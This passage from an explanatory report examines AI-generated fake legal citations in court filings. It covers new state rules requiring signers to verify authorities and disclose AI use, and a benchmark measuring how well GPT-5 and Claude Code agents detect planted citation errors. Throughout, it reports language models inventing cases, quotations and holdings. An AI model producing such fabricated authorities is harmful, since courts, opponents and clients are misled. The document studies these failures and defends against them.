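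The rate of invented citations, including those nobody noticed, would be better evidence. A researcher could draw briefs at random from one state before and after it introduced a tougher rule, check every citation, and do the same in a state that changed nothing. The second state would help to separate the effect of the rule from that of better AI models. The samples would have to be large, because if one brief in 500 contained an invented case, a sample of 5,000 would include only about ten such briefs. Few people could check 5,000 briefs by hand.

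The chance of detection may matter as much as the fine. Suppose courts catch one offender in ten. A $5,000 fine then costs an offender $500 on average. Either raising the fine to $15,000 or catching three offenders in ten would increase that average to $1,500.

### New rules in Florida, Texas and California

Rule 11 does not mention citations, and a signer who made a reasonable inquiry has met its standard even if a citation turns out to be false. Three large states have gone further than Rule 11.

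| Rule | Who is bound | What it requires for citations | Disclosure of AI use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | A reasonable inquiry into whether existing law supports the claims | Not required | In force |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | The authorities exist and are accurately cited | Not required, and local courts may not demand it | In force since June 15, 2026 |
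| Texas Rule 13 | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | The signer has verified that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Not required | Proposed in June 2026; still described as a proposal in October |
| California SB 574 | Lawyers | A responsible lawyer has personally verified every citation | Required | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and a companion opinion, replaced differing local AI orders with one statewide promise made by anyone who signs a filing. Its wording nearly matches the text Judge Barksdale proposed for the federal rule. After giving the signer a chance to be heard, a judge can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

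Under Florida's rule, the signer promises that a filing has good grounds "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but the promise about authorities has no such qualifier. On a literal reading, a lawyer who copied a nonexistent case from a reputable database, as the lawyer in *Gharavi v. Google* might have done, would break the rule. The judge could still decide not to punish an honest mistake. The rule does not define "accurately cited", so it is unclear whether citing a real case but misstating its holding would meet that standard.

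The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) is more specific, because it names quotations and holdings as well as citations. It also makes the signer vouch that they have done the checking. A lawyer who read a brief only for "flow", as LoDuca did, would breach the rule even if every case was real. A note to the rule excludes ordinary disputes about how to interpret a real decision.

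The Texas draft also limits judges by requiring sanctions to be proportionate. Before striking a filing or dismissing a case, a judge must try something milder or explain why it would not work. A parallel rule for appeals extends to references to the trial record, so it would cover invented testimony like that in Aarons's brief. The court expected the changes to take effect on October 1, but Demir still referred that month to what Texas "has proposed".

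Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026) on September 30. Both houses had passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk*. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification into statute* sets out the bill's text as it stood after the last day for floor amendments. That text places the duty to verify citations in the state's version of Rule 11, so if an opponent challenges a filing, the lawyer has the usual 21 days to withdraw it. The duty applies whether or not AI produced the citation.

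The word "personally" matters most, because the lawyer responsible for a filing could no longer trust a colleague to have checked the citations, as LoDuca did in *Mata* and other lawyers did in several 2025 cases. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel objected that this requirement could make legal services more expensive. An earlier version required lawyers to have "read and verified" each authority, but the legislature dropped "read", so it is less clear what verification involves.

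The act also forbids lawyers to delegate "the practice of law" to generative AI. Erin Fraser, a California lawyer who uses such tools, pointed out that the state's courts have never settled what that phrase means and that it might cover research and drafting. ComplexDiscovery noticed a possible drafting error. State law protects clients from fines for their lawyers' baseless legal arguments, but the act renumbers the paragraphs, so the protection may now apply to unverified citations instead.

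The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment that the duty of honesty towards a court includes verifying that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". A second round of public comment closed in August, and the California Supreme Court would have to adopt the change.

### Duties to disclose AI use

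California will require lawyers to tell the court about generative AI in every document they submit, but Florida barred its local courts from imposing any such requirement. Florida's courts may still warn people about the risks. Federal courts also vary. According to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, at least one court in Texas makes lawyers certify AI use on the first page of a brief.

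Senator Tom Umberg, who wrote the California bill, said it "just adds transparency". Judges and opponents can use disclosures to decide which filings deserve a closer look. A duty to disclose could also prompt lawyers to ask how a colleague produced a draft. The K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey* did not know that another firm's outline came from AI, and such a duty would have given them a reason to find out.

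Objections to AI certificates date back to at least 2023, when the Fifth Circuit considered requiring one with every brief. The draft, reproduced in Strench (2023), would have required filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had reviewed all the text it produced. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal largely redundant because existing rules already covered false citations. It also warned of "satellite litigation", or side disputes about whether a certificate was true.

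Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. A notice helps a law clerk choose which briefs to check first when one brief in twenty carries one, but it hardly narrows the search when nineteen in twenty do. Lawyers also cannot disclose AI use they don't know about, such as when a writing aid adds quotations without their noticing. The California act leaves open how lawyers should disclose AI use and whether the duty applies in federal court. Its drafters also removed a clause that would have required judges to disclose AI use in their rulings.

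A filer's promise that the cited authorities exist addresses the harm more directly than disclosure of AI use, because it covers invented citations from any source and a judge can check it. Disclosure is most useful when a filer might not otherwise ask where the text came from.

### How a checking agent works

Software could test such promises on far more filings than law clerks can. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite, short for Legal Phantom Citation, to measure how well it does so. The benchmark has 1,300 short passages:

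- 1,000 come from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of these passages.
- 300 are statements of a case's holding that language models wrote for the study by Dahl and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues checked them against Westlaw, only 42 were free of hallucination.

The errors are of the five types that Liu and colleagues identified in real filings. The last column gives the share found by the most thorough checker, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.

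| Error | How the researchers made it | Found by the GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Random numbers with the name of a reporter that does not exist | 100% |
| Wrong case name | Name or number exchanged for another case's | 100% |
| Wrong page | Page reference moved to an earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% |
| Altered quotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95.2% |
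| Misstated holding | Meaning changed, or a model's own false statement used | 83.2% |

The agent caught every nonexistent citation, but the invented reporter names made these errors easier to spot than the one in *Varghese*, which was cited to a real reporter series. The agent also caught every citation of the second type, which is closer to the *Mata* filing, where the *Holliday* citation paired an invented case name with a real case's number.

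An agent is a language model that can use tools repeatedly before it answers. This one works through a passage as follows:

1. It lists every citation, quotation and claimed holding, and marks each as pending.
2. It looks up a citation on CourtListener. If nothing comes back, it can search there by keyword or try the open web.
3. If it finds the decision, it opens the text and searches for the quoted words or the claimed holding.
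4. It changes the entry to correct or hallucinated, or leaves it pending, and chooses its next step.
5. It stops when it has finished the list or taken 30 steps, and reports the passages it considers false.

The written list serves as the agent's memory. Liu and colleagues tried another design without one, and it lost track of its decisions during long searches. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors as an agent with tools but only 58.2% when it judged the same passages without them.

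### Errors found and false alarms

The benchmark measures recall, the share of errors a checker finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are right. It uses both because a checker that flagged everything would find every error. The GPT-5 agent had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%.

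For every 100 planted errors, the GPT-5 agent raises about 207 flags. About 84 of these (40.8%) are correct, and about 120 are false alarms. Claude Code raises about 83 flags, of which about 63 are correct and about 20 are false alarms.

Which is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking the GPT-5 agent's flags would take about 17 hours and checking Claude Code's about seven. The extra ten hours would uncover about 21 more errors, or one every half hour. That might be worthwhile for a lawyer facing a $15,000 fine but not for a clerk screening hundreds of filings. The two models ran in different agents, so this is partly a comparison of software design. Both models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, which may do better.

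False alarms would make up a much larger share of flags in ordinary briefs. In the benchmark, about one citation in four contains an error, leaving roughly three correct citations for every false one. The results therefore imply about 40 false alarms per 100 correct citations for the GPT-5 agent and about six for Claude Code. Suppose a set of briefs has 1,000 citations, of which ten are false:

| | Errors found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
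|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | about 8 | about 400 | 2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | about 6 | about 64 | 9% |

These figures are rough, since a single citation can produce several flags and real errors differ from planted ones. But whatever the exact numbers, when errors are rare, even a small false alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. A court should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look up the case, never as proof of misconduct.

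Some apparent false alarms were real mistakes. The agent found more than ten typing errors that lawyers had made before 2022, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and the researchers corrected their answer key.

### Why page numbers and holdings are hard

Wrong page references were the hardest errors for the GPT-5 agent, mostly because of missing data. The page numbers come from commercial publishers' editions, and free copies of decisions often omit them. About one in five of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. An agent can find a sentence in a copy without page numbers but can't tell which page it was printed on.

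Catching a misstated holding requires judgement as well as access to the opinion. To plant one such error, the researchers took a brief that correctly said parole commissioners could be sued when they acted under a particular District of Columbia statute, and replaced the statute with the Eighth Amendment. The altered sentence is grammatical and cites the right case, so the agent has to find the relevant passage and notice that the legal basis differs. Claude Code found only 66.4% of misstated holdings. A checker with that record could easily have missed Howe's misuse of *Washington* and *Anthony*.

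The agents also wasted steps. The GPT-5 agent reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of passages, and on 39.7% it looked up the same citation more than once. Claude Code repeated lookups less often, but 21.5% of its requests to CourtListener failed because it guessed at tool calls without first looking up which tools were available. The passages had a median of two citations, while the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. Checking that brief at the GPT-5 agent's average pace would take well over 4,000 steps.

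### Unequal access to case law

The limits of free databases affect people as well as software. CourtListener had no match for 2,854, or about 10%, of the 27,949 citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues originally downloaded. Most of the unmatched citations used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that CourtListener lacked, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9%. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged 25% and confirmed 40 through other sources.

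A lawyer with a subscription can resolve such doubts in a minute, but a self-represented litigant may have to pay to do so. Commercial services can charge up to $100 for a single search, and the federal courts' records system charges by the page. CourtListener is free but does not show whether later courts have overturned a decision. Florida nevertheless requires the same promise from lawyers and self-represented litigants, and Texas proposes to do the same.

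Liu and colleagues warn that raising penalties without improving access could drive self-represented litigants to give up AI altogether, although they may have the most to gain from it. They recommend free public access to all case law, along with guidance on AI and checking tools for people without lawyers. Access alone would not be enough, since Howe had Westlaw and still misstated two cases available there, but it would make the duty to verify fairer. In Canada, the free public database CanLII covers every court, with generally complete records since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could reasonably write that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".
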